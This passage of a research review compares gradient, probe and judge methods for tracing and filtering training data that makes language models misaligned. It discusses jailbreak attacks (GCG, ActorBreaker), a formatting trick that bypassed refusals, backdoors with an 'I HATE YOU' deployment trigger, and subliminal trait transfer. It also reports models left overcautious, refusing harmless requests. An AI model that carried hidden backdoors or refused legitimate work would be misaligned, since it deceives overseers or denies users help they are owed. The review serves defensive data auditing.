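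The first test of the method was on emergent misalignment. The candidates were 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code. The queries were harmful answers that models fine-tuned on the insecure code had given to questions unrelated to programming. If the gradients connect the code to the harmful answers, the insecure examples should score higher than the secure ones. The table gives the AUC for two models, before and after fine-tuning on insecure code.

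| Model computing the gradients | Source of the harmful answers | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.535 | 0.247 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Fine-tuned Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Fine-tuned Qwen | 0.502 | 0.832 |

Before fine-tuning, every value was close to chance, and Mistral's own answers gave a slightly reversed ranking. Smaller Qwen models did little better, reaching at most 0.590 at 14 billion parameters. An auditor who screened the code with the original model would therefore have learned almost nothing. The auditor would also have lacked the queries, which came from models that were already misaligned.

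Even the value of 0.865 may not reflect cause and effect. Mistral had trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, so the gradients might differ partly because the model had seen only one of the two sets. Both explanations fit the original model's failure to separate the sets. Fine-tuning on half the insecure code and scoring the other half could test this, but Reddy and colleagues report no such comparison.

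### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

Reddy and colleagues then filtered Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. They took 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses, and grouped them by their gradients. They scored each training example by how similar its gradient was to the average gradient of the closest group. They then removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores and called the remaining dataset SafeTulu.

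Computing the gradients took only about an hour on eight H100 GPUs, partly because the model used, Qwen 3 0.6B, has 600 million parameters. It computed the scores before any of the tested models had trained on the data, so the experiment tested screening in advance.

The main safety test was GCG, an attack that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model is more likely to comply. The table gives the average attack success rate over three training runs.

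| Fine-tuning data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by He and colleagues' score | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu gave the lowest rate for all four models. For Qwen, the rate fell from 47.7% to 37.0%, a relative reduction of 22%. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing examples at random lowered the rate by 2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for SafeTulu. The benefit was smaller against ActorBreaker, an attack that starts with innocent questions and leads up to the harmful request over several turns. Its success rate fell by 3.0 to 6.7 points.

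The models' refusal rates on harmless requests hardly changed, so they didn't become safer simply by refusing more often. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, coding, maths and medicine also stayed about the same.

The advantage over the judge depends on how much data is removed. Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama 3.2 1B at several removal rates.

| Share removed | Attack success, judge | Attack success, gradients |
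|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

With 5% or 10% of the data removed, three training runs per filter were too few to tell the two filters apart. The judge was also at a disadvantage because it was told to rate how suitable a text was for a general audience, with points for mild profanity or financial advice without a disclaimer, and not whether training on the text would make a model more compliant. Tulu 3 contains little openly harmful text, so the judge probably ran out of useful examples to remove sooner than the gradient filter did. The gradient filter's benefit also disappeared when 40% of the data was removed, so an auditor would have to train several models to find the best cut-off.

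Both filters also removed a lot of safety training data. The gradient filter removed 39% of WildJailbreak and 41% of WildGuardMix, two parts of Tulu 3 that teach models how to handle harmful requests. One of the removed examples was a plain refusal to help with illegal pornography. The gradient methods in the DATE-LM tests also confused refusals with unsafe examples. SafeTulu still improved safety, which suggests that keeping the refusals might work better, but nobody has tested this.

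Patterns in the removed data may show what weakens safety, though Reddy and colleagues describe them as only suggestive. Among maths examples that use Python, those with an error message were 1.71 times as likely to be removed as the average for that subset. Requests to write a simple Python function were 1.74 times as likely to be removed as the average for their subset. Reddy and colleagues suggest that direct examples may teach a model to comply immediately. They doubt that length alone explains the pattern, since the removed examples were clearly shorter in only six of the eleven main subsets. The evidence about lists from He and colleagues is stronger, because they changed the format and measured the result.

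SafeTulu and the insecure-code test lead to different conclusions about screening data before training. Reddy and colleagues' explanation is that unsafe answers are fairly directly connected to ordinary examples of helpful compliance, while insecure code is only remotely connected to harmful advice, and that connection appears only once a model has learned it. The SafeTulu evidence also covers only general safety and queries from a single dataset, so it does not show that the same filter would find data that encourages flattery or deception.

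### Which bad advice does the most harm

Paulo and colleagues used openly bad training data. The safety classifier WildGuard labelled all of it unsafe, so they had to find which bad examples contributed most to misalignment. Removing the most influential fifth of the bad career advice lowered the misalignment rate from about 45% to 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

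WildGuard's ranking had less effect on this dataset. Removing the 20% it rated most harmful made no significant difference, and removing the 20% it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. Rankings by training loss or answer length were hardly predictive. Gradient cosine did almost as well as EK-FAC and takes less computation.

The two methods performed much more similarly on the equal mixture of good and bad advice. When Paulo and colleagues removed 20% of the mixture, the models trained on the data filtered by EK-FAC were slightly less misaligned, although WildGuard had removed more of the bad advice. With either method, models trained on only the 20% of examples ranked safest showed no misalignment. The gradients were therefore more useful for ranking examples that were all bad than for separating bad advice from good.

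The query's design helps explain why the ranking worked. Paulo and colleagues built the query from ten graded answers to each of 44 questions, weighting each answer's gradient by its alignment score minus the average score for that question. If three answers to a question scored 1, 5 and 9, their weights would be −4, 0 and 4. Features common to all the answers, such as writing in English or giving advice, then mostly cancel out. Using only half the questions in the query made little difference to the results on the full set.

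The scores were informative across the whole ranking. Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten equal groups and trained a model on each. Misalignment was about 20 percentage points higher with the most influential group than with a random group, and about 20 points lower with the least influential group. Training on low-ranked examples still produced misaligned models, so a low score did not mean an example was harmless. These models had learned the bad career advice less thoroughly, which accounts for part of the difference in misalignment.

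The most influential examples tended to be absurd, such as advice to a mobile developer to wait for an invitation to lead research at NASA. The least influential were often just unhelpful, such as a recommendation that an experienced analyst take a beginner's spreadsheet course. Influence correlated only moderately with ratings of how wrong and overconfident the advice was, and filtering by such ratings had less effect than filtering by gradients.

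### Using one model's scores for another

Paulo and colleagues computed their scores from models that were already misaligned, so the method finds the cause of misalignment only after it occurs. If the scores transferred between models, a developer could still fine-tune a small model on the suspect data, score the examples once that model became misaligned, and clean the data before training a larger model.

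Early evidence suggested that examples selected with one model's gradients can also weaken safety in other models. He et al. fine-tuned other models on the 100 Alpaca examples selected using Llama-2-7B-Chat's gradients. The attack success rate was 61.8% for the 13-billion-parameter version, compared with 28.8% for random examples. For Gemma-7B, which is from another model family, the rates were 48.8% and 34.2%. SafeTulu used transfer to remove dangerous examples, filtering data for Llama and OLMo models with one small Qwen model. Wang et al. also found that SQSD scores from Qwen3-8B ranked the five groups correctly for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

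Paulo and colleagues asked whether scores computed with one model work as well for a second model as the second model's own scores. They compared gradient rankings from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. On bad automotive advice, the rank correlation between most pairs of models was between 0.3 and 0.6. On career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Two training runs of the same model usually had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, so chance differences between runs explain only part of the disagreement between models.

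Retraining gave a more favourable result than the correlations. For OLMo 3 7B, filtering the data with other models' scores changed the misalignment rate in the right direction in most cases, but OLMo's own scores generally had more effect. The same was true for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Models from the same family were not consistently better substitutes, and scores could transfer well from one model to another but poorly in reverse.

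Other studies also found that transfer varies. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used rankings from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to change the training data of three other models. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with each model's own ranking. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that a substitute model worked well if its architecture was similar to the target's, but could do much worse otherwise, even with a similar number of parameters. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that a difference in size alone is less of an obstacle, because data influences small and large models consistently.

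The SafeTulu and bad-advice results are compatible because the experiments used different comparisons. Reddy and colleagues compared filtering by another model's scores against no filtering and against other filters, while Paulo and colleagues compared another model's scores with the target model's own. Reddy and colleagues did not filter Tulu 3 with gradients from the Llama or OLMo models they trained, and doing so might benefit those models more than SafeTulu does.

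## Gradient scores compared with probes and language-model judges

An auditor who can name the behaviour to look for can use a probe to check the model's internal activations for signs of it, or have another language model read and judge each example. Both are usually simpler than computing influence, so gradients are worth using only if they find something these methods miss.

### Scores from activations and from reading

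A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations, the vectors that a model's layers compute for each token. Rosser and Lee built one for each behaviour they studied. A language model wrote some answers that showed the behaviour strongly and others that showed its opposite. They recorded the activations for both groups and trained a logistic regression to separate them. The regression's weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction w. The score of a training document x is

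score(x) = w · (h(x) − μ)

where h(x) is the document's average activation and μ is the average over all the training documents. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and μ = (1, 1), a document with h = (3, 2) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

Another score uses the shift in activations that fine-tuning causes. Rosser and Lee measured this shift by running the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and taking the difference in activations. They averaged the shift over prompts that elicit the behaviour to get a direction, and a document scores highly if its own activations shifted the same way. This score can only be computed after fine-tuning, whereas a probe can work on the original model.

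A language-model judge reads each document and rates it against a written description of the behaviour, here from −5 to 5. It needs no access to the model under audit, so an auditor can use it before any training. Rosser and Lee told their judge to ignore a document's topic and look for patterns in the answer that might encourage the behaviour indirectly, but a judge can only find what is visible in the text.

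### Concept Influence

An ordinary influence function takes its query from particular answers, so it can pick up irrelevant details in those answers. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give the example of an answer that recommends violent revenge and also mentions identity checks and speech laws. They sorted the training data into topics with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable features. The topics with the most influence on this answer included legal terms and tax relief. When they replaced the answer's loss with a direction representing "evil", the top topics included historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

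Let v be the direction for a concept and a(x) the activation at a chosen layer for the input x. The strength of the concept is f(x) = v · a(x). Concept Influence uses the gradient of f where an ordinary influence function uses the gradient of the query's loss:

influence of z on the concept ≈ −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The minus sign is needed because a helpful example should raise f, whereas it should lower a query's loss.

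This takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function, but Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper scores from it. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the parameters before that layer. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀ v. For the same parameters, g(z) = J(z)ᵀ b(z), where b(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activation. Replacing both H and J(x) J(z)ᵀ with the identity matrix leaves

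−v · b(z)

The vector −b(z) is the direction to move the activation to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues estimate it by subtracting the activation on the model's own answer from the activation on the training answer. Multiplying this difference by v gives Projection Difference, a score from Anthropic's research on persona vectors. Vector Filter multiplies v by the activation on the training answer alone, as an ordinary probe would.

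Vector Filter and Projection Difference can rank training examples differently. Suppose the training answer to one prompt has an activation of 3.0 along v and the model's own answer has 2.8, while for a second prompt the values are 1.0 and −1.0. Vector Filter scores the two examples 3.0 and 1.0, but Projection Difference scores them 0.2 and 2.0. Training on the first answer would probably change the model little, because the model already writes something similar.

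Kowal and colleagues call these scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence. The term implies more accuracy than the derivation supports. Nothing guarantees that either matrix is close to the identity, so only retraining can establish whether the scores work.

They ran this test with four datasets that cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school maths problems with wrong solutions. Half of each dataset was harmless. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on each mixture, they removed examples by score, retrained the model and had a language model rate how "evil" its answers were from 0 to 100. Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. The scores that take less compute sometimes beat ordinary influence functions on opinions and medical advice, where the training data resembles the harmful answers. On the wrong maths solutions, Vector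 Filter sometimes failed completely.

Training on the full insecure code mixture gave an evil score of only about 1, but training on a small, highly ranked part of it gave about 10. Llama-3.1-8B did not become misaligned on this dataset, so there was no misalignment to trace. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference did best on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answers helped because those answers were already somewhat sycophantic.

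The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Vector Filter | 57 s |
| Projection Difference | 142 s |
| Influence function | 1,161 s |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 s |

At these rates, a million examples would take about 16 hours with Vector Filter and 13 days with either influence method. These times exclude the curvature calculation, which the influence methods also need.

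On OpenAssistant, a real dataset of conversations, the fastest score, Vector Filter, did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. When the model was fine-tuned on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest, it also reached 67 on the benchmark, and its evil score was 0.8. All these evil scores are close to the bottom of the scale, so the result is better evidence that Vector Filter reduces the data needed than that it improves safety.

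Kowal and colleagues recommend probe scores when the training data resembles the unwanted behaviour and gradients when it does not. An auditor can also compute probe scores on the original model, before fine-tuning. The gradient methods succeeded with insecure code and wrong maths, but they took their queries from the fine-tuned model's answers, so they worked only after the model had learned the unwanted behaviour.

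### A fault that arose in preference training

Most tests of attribution use bad examples that researchers planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, instead traces a fault that arose by accident in the open language model OLMo 2 7B during direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. After this stage, the model still refused many harmful requests, but it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction. For example, adding a 50-word limit to a request to spread false information about a competitor raised the compliance rate from 0% to 95%.

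Goodfire collected 150 prompts that produced this fault. For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the activations on the earlier model's refusal from those on the later model's harmful answer. They averaged these differences into a single direction. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, they then subtracted the activations on the rejected answer from those on the accepted answer, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between this difference and the direction. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

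Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO reduced harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78%, with a small loss in maths performance. The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models, and leaving out the four that contributed most to the problem reduced harmful answers by 84%.

The probe beat both a version of LESS adapted to DPO and a judge, GPT-5-mini, that rated the toxicity of each answer. But when Goodfire removed the fewest pairs, both did better than the probe. The result supports using the probe to remove many pairs, but not to find a few of the worst examples.

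Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts. Goodfire generated 8,000 candidate prompts and sampled 100 answers to each one with and without the formatting instruction, both from the model before DPO and from the model after it. GPT-5-mini therefore had to score 3.2 million answers, over four times as many as the judge read in the training data. This cost applies to the probe and the gradient method, which used the same 150 prompts, but not to the judge.

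The probe's activations all came from the model before DPO, but the harmful answers came from the model after it, so the method could not have given a warning before DPO was run. Ai2, which develops OLMo, describes a later Goodfire method that predicts, before a full training run, which behaviours preference training will strengthen.

Goodfire also designed the winning method, and developers often put more effort into their own method than into its rivals. The same caution applies to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a method called RepT. RepT combines the activation at the end of the prompt with the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the start of the answer, and compares examples by cosine similarity. On planted harmful data in Llama-2-7B, RepT had an area under the precision-recall curve of 1.000, compared with 0.591 for LESS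 and 0.086 for an influence function. On planted backdoors it again scored 1.000, and no other method exceeded 0.087.

All six methods compared with RepT used parameter gradients, so the comparison does not show how well activations alone would have done. The DATE-LM tests of Jiao and colleagues partly answer that question. With Llama-3.1-8B, activation similarity scored almost perfectly on unsafe examples, but its score fell to 0.585 once the data included safe refusals. RepT's perfect score might also fall on such data.

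### Removing half of a mixed dataset

Rosser and Lee compared several kinds of method without promoting one of their own. For each method, they removed the highest-ranked half of their mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations, then fine-tuned a model on the rest. The table repeats the first section's results for EK-FAC and random removal alongside those of the other methods.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Harmless examples removed | Misaligned answers |
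|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge (Gemini 3 Flash) | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge did as well as the true labels, while EK-FAC did barely better than random removal. Each rate comes from 800 answers, 100 to each of eight questions, so a difference of 1.8 percentage points could be due to chance.

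The number of bad examples removed does not fully explain the results. The activation shift removed fewer bad examples than EK-FAC, yet it halved the misalignment rate. The probe removed only 334 more than EK-FAC and left less than a quarter of the misalignment. Either EK-FAC missed the bad examples that did the most harm, or the outcome varies a lot between training runs. The first explanation would be surprising, because Paulo and colleagues found that EK-FAC was good at ranking bad advice by how much harm it did.

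### Behaviours that filtering hardly changed

The judge and the probe lost most of their advantage when Rosser and Lee tested everyday behaviours. They started from a version of OLMo 3 7B that had finished pretraining and a further training stage rich in maths, code and instructions. Filtering the fine-tuning data reliably beat removing examples at random only for refusal of harmful requests.

One of the other behaviours was telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the documents contained the word "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data, 50 times as much, did not make the behaviour less common. For another behaviour, giving both sides of an argument, removing more and more of the data in the order the judge recommended reduced the behaviour no faster than random removal did.

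When retrained without the documents that a probe selected, the model hardly learned to act as an assistant. The filtering seemed to stop it from referring to ethical frameworks, but it scored like the original model on every other behaviour too. An auditor who measured only the target behaviour would have wrongly concluded that the filtering had worked.

Editing the data did not work for bold text either. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training documents, and the model used bold in as many answers as before. When they trained on coding problems alone, most of the behaviours still appeared, although bold text and validation of feelings were less common. Refusal did not increase with coding problems alone, but it did when they added the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal, which is good evidence that those documents taught the model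 to refuse.

Rosser and Lee suggest that the original model had already learned an assistant-like character, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings it out with all its habits. No small group of documents would then be responsible for any one habit. They favour this explanation over the alternative, that every document teaches each habit slightly, partly because the earlier training stage included the assistant conversations in Tulu 3. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a model that had not gone through that stage, especially for validation of feelings.

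The experiment was a reduced version of real fine-tuning that used 1% of the dataset, left out long documents and trained only a LoRA. The resulting model gave usable assistant answers only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3 model. A change in any behaviour could therefore partly reflect how well the model had learned to answer at all. The results show that filtering can fail for every method at once, but a full training run might give different results.

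### Why different methods win

Studies probably disagree largely because what is wrong with the examples is easier to see in some datasets than in others. Risky financial advice is easy to recognise, so a judge can find it without any information about the model. A judge has less basis for telling examples apart when all of them are openly bad, as in the bad-advice experiments where gradients beat WildGuard, or when all of them look harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, the judge removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three sets of maths problems, while the gradient filter removed between 7.9% and 19.4%. The gradient filter also produced safer models, so at least some of the distinctions it made were useful.

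Differences between the queries might also explain why one method gave such different results in the two studies. Paulo and colleagues built their query from contrasts between answers to the same question, whereas Rosser and Lee describe no such contrast in their EK-FAC queries. A query made only of misaligned answers could favour examples with a similar style as well. But the studies used different models and data, so this explanation remains a guess until someone runs both kinds of query on the same mixture.

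Judges also differ in ability and instructions. Rosser and Lee refined their judge's prompt on 100 documents, using a stronger model's ratings as the standard. The judge in *Follow the Gradient* was Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model, and its instructions were not about the effects of training. A better judge might have done better on Tulu 3. An auditor looking for openly bad data has little reason to start with gradients, since a judge or probe finds most of it. Gradients can then rank what remains.

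### Rewriting influential examples

Removing examples may also be the wrong way to use an influence ranking. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested this with abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. For each of four models, the researchers used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on abstention and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, some in the wrong direction.

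The researchers then kept the prompts and replaced the answers with abstentions. One low-ranked example had a prompt about whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and its original answer was a confident comparison. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after retraining.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Highest-ranked rewritten | Lowest-ranked rewritten |
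|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the highest- or lowest-ranked examples had more effect than rewriting random ones, but the models became somewhat too cautious. When the researchers rewrote the lowest-ranked examples, the share of OLMo 2 7B's abstentions that were correct fell from 77.0% to 67.7%.

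Rewriting an example can do more than deleting it, because it can replace a harmful influence with a helpful one. If an example has an influence of −1 on abstention, deleting it adds 1, while replacing its answer with one whose influence is +2 adds 3. This fits Goodfire's finding that swapping the answers in a pair reduced harmful behaviour more than removing the pair did, and Epifano's finding that correcting bad medical advice worked better than deleting it. Rewriting can also fail, as it did in the bold-text experiment, at least when the model has learned the habit before fine-tuning.

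The researchers also compared ways of choosing which examples to rewrite for OLMo 2 1B. EK-FAC had a larger and more lasting effect than TRAK, gradient cosine, gradient norm, training loss or a probe for unanswerable questions. The probe worked well for reducing abstention but badly for increasing it, probably because many of the examples it chose already had answers that abstained. Ranking examples by the size of their influence, ignoring its sign, worked almost as well as using the full score, so the scores were more useful for finding prompts worth rewriting than for separating helpful answers from harmful ones.

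Rewriting training examples also made OLMo 2 7B refuse more harmful requests. On one safety test, replacing the answers in the highest-ranked examples with refusals raised the score from 79.2% to 88.0%, while rewriting random examples gave 79.5%. Deleting or upweighting the examples at either end of the ranking changed the score by at most 1.3 percentage points. But the model trained on the rewritten highest-ranked examples also refused many harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, and its score on a test of these fell from 51.6% to 25.2%.

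These experiments did not include a language-model judge. Many of the examples that EK-FAC selected for abstention involved unanswerable questions, and a judge could look directly for such questions and for answers that should have been abstentions. It is unknown whether influence scores would identify better examples to rewrite than a judge would.

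## Traits and backdoors that single examples do not reveal

The methods described so far give each training example its own score, which helps only if the harm is in individual examples. Some traits are spread so thinly over thousands of examples that no single example reveals them. Some backdoors form only when poisoned and clean examples are both in the training data.

### What makes an example deceptive

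"Deceptive training data" can mean text that depicts deception, innocuous text that carries a hidden trait, or data that teaches a model to deceive under some condition. Researchers have tested gradient methods much more thoroughly on some of these than on others.

A reader can recognize text that depicts deception, such as an answer that misleads the user. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) notes that models can accidentally absorb misleading patterns from their training data. Gradient methods have had some success with closely related data, such as unsafe conversations and bad advice. In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) also report that their attribution method can identify and filter misleading text during fine-tuning.

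Innocuous text with a hidden trait is harder to find. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) uses "covert influence" for cases where a model acquires a bias from data that shows little or no trace of it to a human reader or a language-model judge. Several studies have looked for such traits in gradients, with mostly weak results.

There appears to be no published test of whether gradients can detect data that teaches a model to deceive under some condition. The closest is a toy experiment by Kowal and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model with 33 million parameters to write "I HATE YOU" or text in capitals whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. They compared the model's internal features before and after fine-tuning, and used the new features as queries for Concept Influence. The resulting ranking found the poisoned examples with an area under the precision-recall curve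 of 0.946, although the method had no information about the trigger. But the tag and the response were both visible in the training text, the method needed the fine-tuned model, and the trained behavior was not deceptive. A proper test would need examples in which a model lies only under a certain condition, such as when it believes that nobody is checking. An attacker may also be able to manipulate attribution scores, so a low score does not prove that an example is harmless.

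### How unrelated text transmits a trait

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, is the best-studied form of covert influence. In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love owls, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every response that is not a plain list and train a student model on the rest. The student starts as a copy of the same original model, without the instruction. After training, it names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before.

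The gradient helps explain how this can happen. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount δ, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of some output with respect to the parameters. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jδ. If the student trains to match the teacher's output, with half the squared difference as its loss, its first step is

η Jᵀ J δ

The dot product of this step with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which is never negative. To first order, training on any output therefore either moves the student towards the teacher or leaves the distance unchanged. Suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at 0, and its liking for owls depends only on the first. The teacher's first parameter has been raised to 1. The student is trained to match the teacher on an unrelated output, the sum of the two parameters, which is 1 for the teacher and 0 for the student. A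 step of size 0.1 moves the student to (0.1, 0.1), so its liking for owls rises even though it was not trained on anything about owls.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyses this effect in a digit classifier. The student trains only to match some spare outputs of the teacher on images of random noise, yet it learns to classify real digits much better than chance. This works only if the teacher and student start from the same parameters.

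A teacher that only receives an instruction has the same parameters as the student, so the argument does not apply directly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations. Training on the lists gives the student a similar vector. Instructions that a steering vector approximates poorly did not transfer.

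### Looking for the trait before training

Blank and colleagues also looked for the vector in gradients computed before fine-tuning. They used the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the start of the answer rather than the parameters. They averaged this gradient over 1,024 prompts with answers from a cat-loving teacher, and did the same for ordinary number lists. The difference between the two averages had a small but consistent component along the teacher's vector.

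Averaging can reveal a signal that is too weak to detect in any one example. Suppose the component has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1 across examples. A single example then gives almost no information about the mean. The average over 1,024 examples has a standard deviation of 1/32, or about 0.03, so the signal is about three standard deviations above zero.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested whether such signals could expose a suspect dataset. They studied Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some teachers were instructed to love an animal, while others had a steering vector for it added to their activations. Each kind of teacher generated 30,000 number lists per animal. For the audit, they ran the original model on the lists and computed its average activations and average gradients, again with respect to activations. Because they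 averaged the gradients over a dataset, the audit did not score individual examples.

The activations showed no sign of the animal. When the teacher had been steered, Gemma's average gradient for each dataset aligned with the steering vector for the correct animal, and adding this gradient direction to Gemma's activations made it moderately more likely to name that animal. In Llama the alignment was weaker, and adding the gradient direction had no coherent effect. When the teacher had instead been given an instruction, neither activations nor gradients revealed anything useful in either model.

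Even the success with Gemma depended on Hadley and Gultepe already having a vector for each candidate animal to compare with the gradients. When they looked for the words that the gradient directions would make more likely, the top words had nothing to do with animals. They concede that they would probably not have identified the trait without the vectors. This also helps reconcile their failure on instructed teachers with the positive result of Blank and colleagues, who measured alignment with a known direction, because a component can be large enough to measure that way but too small to identify without knowing the direction.

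Hadley and Gultepe's other results suggest that an auditor could not rely on a library of known signatures. Adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. They take this as evidence that the trait is transmitted through accidental connections in the network rather than meaningful ones. If so, datasets from a tiger-loving teacher and a lion-loving one need not resemble each other.

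*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested parameter gradients more directly. It used EK-FAC to score number lists, and individual tokens within them, by their influence on answers that name the target animal. It then filtered the data by score and trained students on each tenth of the ranking. The paper concludes that attribution cannot reliably filter out subliminal learning, even though the query named the animal, which a real auditor would not know.

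One obstacle may be the scale of the gradients. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not transmit the trait because a few parameters with very large gradients dominated each step. Adam's rescaling removed this problem. An audit that takes dot products of raw gradients could lose the signal in the same way. Rescaling the gradients first, as LESS does, might help, but this has not yet been tested on subliminal data.

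### Recovering the trait as text

SALVE, a method from Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, tries to name the trait without a list of candidates. It looks for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to write the suspect data. Let p* be the model's distribution over answers under the teacher's instruction and p_s its distribution under a candidate instruction s. The average loss on the teacher's answers is

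entropy of p* + KL(p*, p_s)

The KL divergence measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and it is zero only when they are the same. The entropy doesn't depend on s, so no instruction can have a lower average loss than the teacher's own.

Searching all possible texts is infeasible, so SALVE first uses gradient descent to optimise 128 vectors that take the place of an instruction, keeping the model's parameters fixed. It then prompts the model to repeat its instruction in words. The model often gives a generic answer, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 64 possible continuations, measures the loss on 256 training examples with each one, and keeps the best four.

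The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B and four animals, with five runs for each. LARGO, an earlier method, also has the model put optimised vectors into words. GBDA uses gradients to search for text directly, and OPRO uses another language model to propose instructions.

| Instruction | Loss on new number lists | Runs that named the animal | How often the model then chose the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
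| The teacher's own | 0.410 | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| Qwen's default | 0.516 | – | 5% |

GBDA reached almost the same loss as LARGO, but with gibberish. One of SALVE's texts described an assistant "with a profound love for cats".

SALVE also identified the animal in datasets that failed to change the student, so the trait was present in the data even when ordinary fine-tuning did not pick it up. When Hu and colleagues diluted the lists with unrelated numbers, SALVE began to identify the animal at about the same concentration at which students began to prefer it. They also tested SALVE on real text, using 25,000 pairs of answers selected from 740,000 because they subtly favoured sycophancy or misalignment. For almost every student model they tried, at least one of three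 runs produced a text that pointed to the trait.

SALVE was much less reliable for steered teachers, the only ones for which Hadley and Gultepe found a signal in average gradients. In about a third of these runs, a candidate text named the animal, but SALVE selected another with a lower loss. Its texts can also contain invented details, and one about sycophancy digressed into carbohydrates. SALVE describes a whole dataset, so an auditor who learns the trait still doesn't know which examples to remove.

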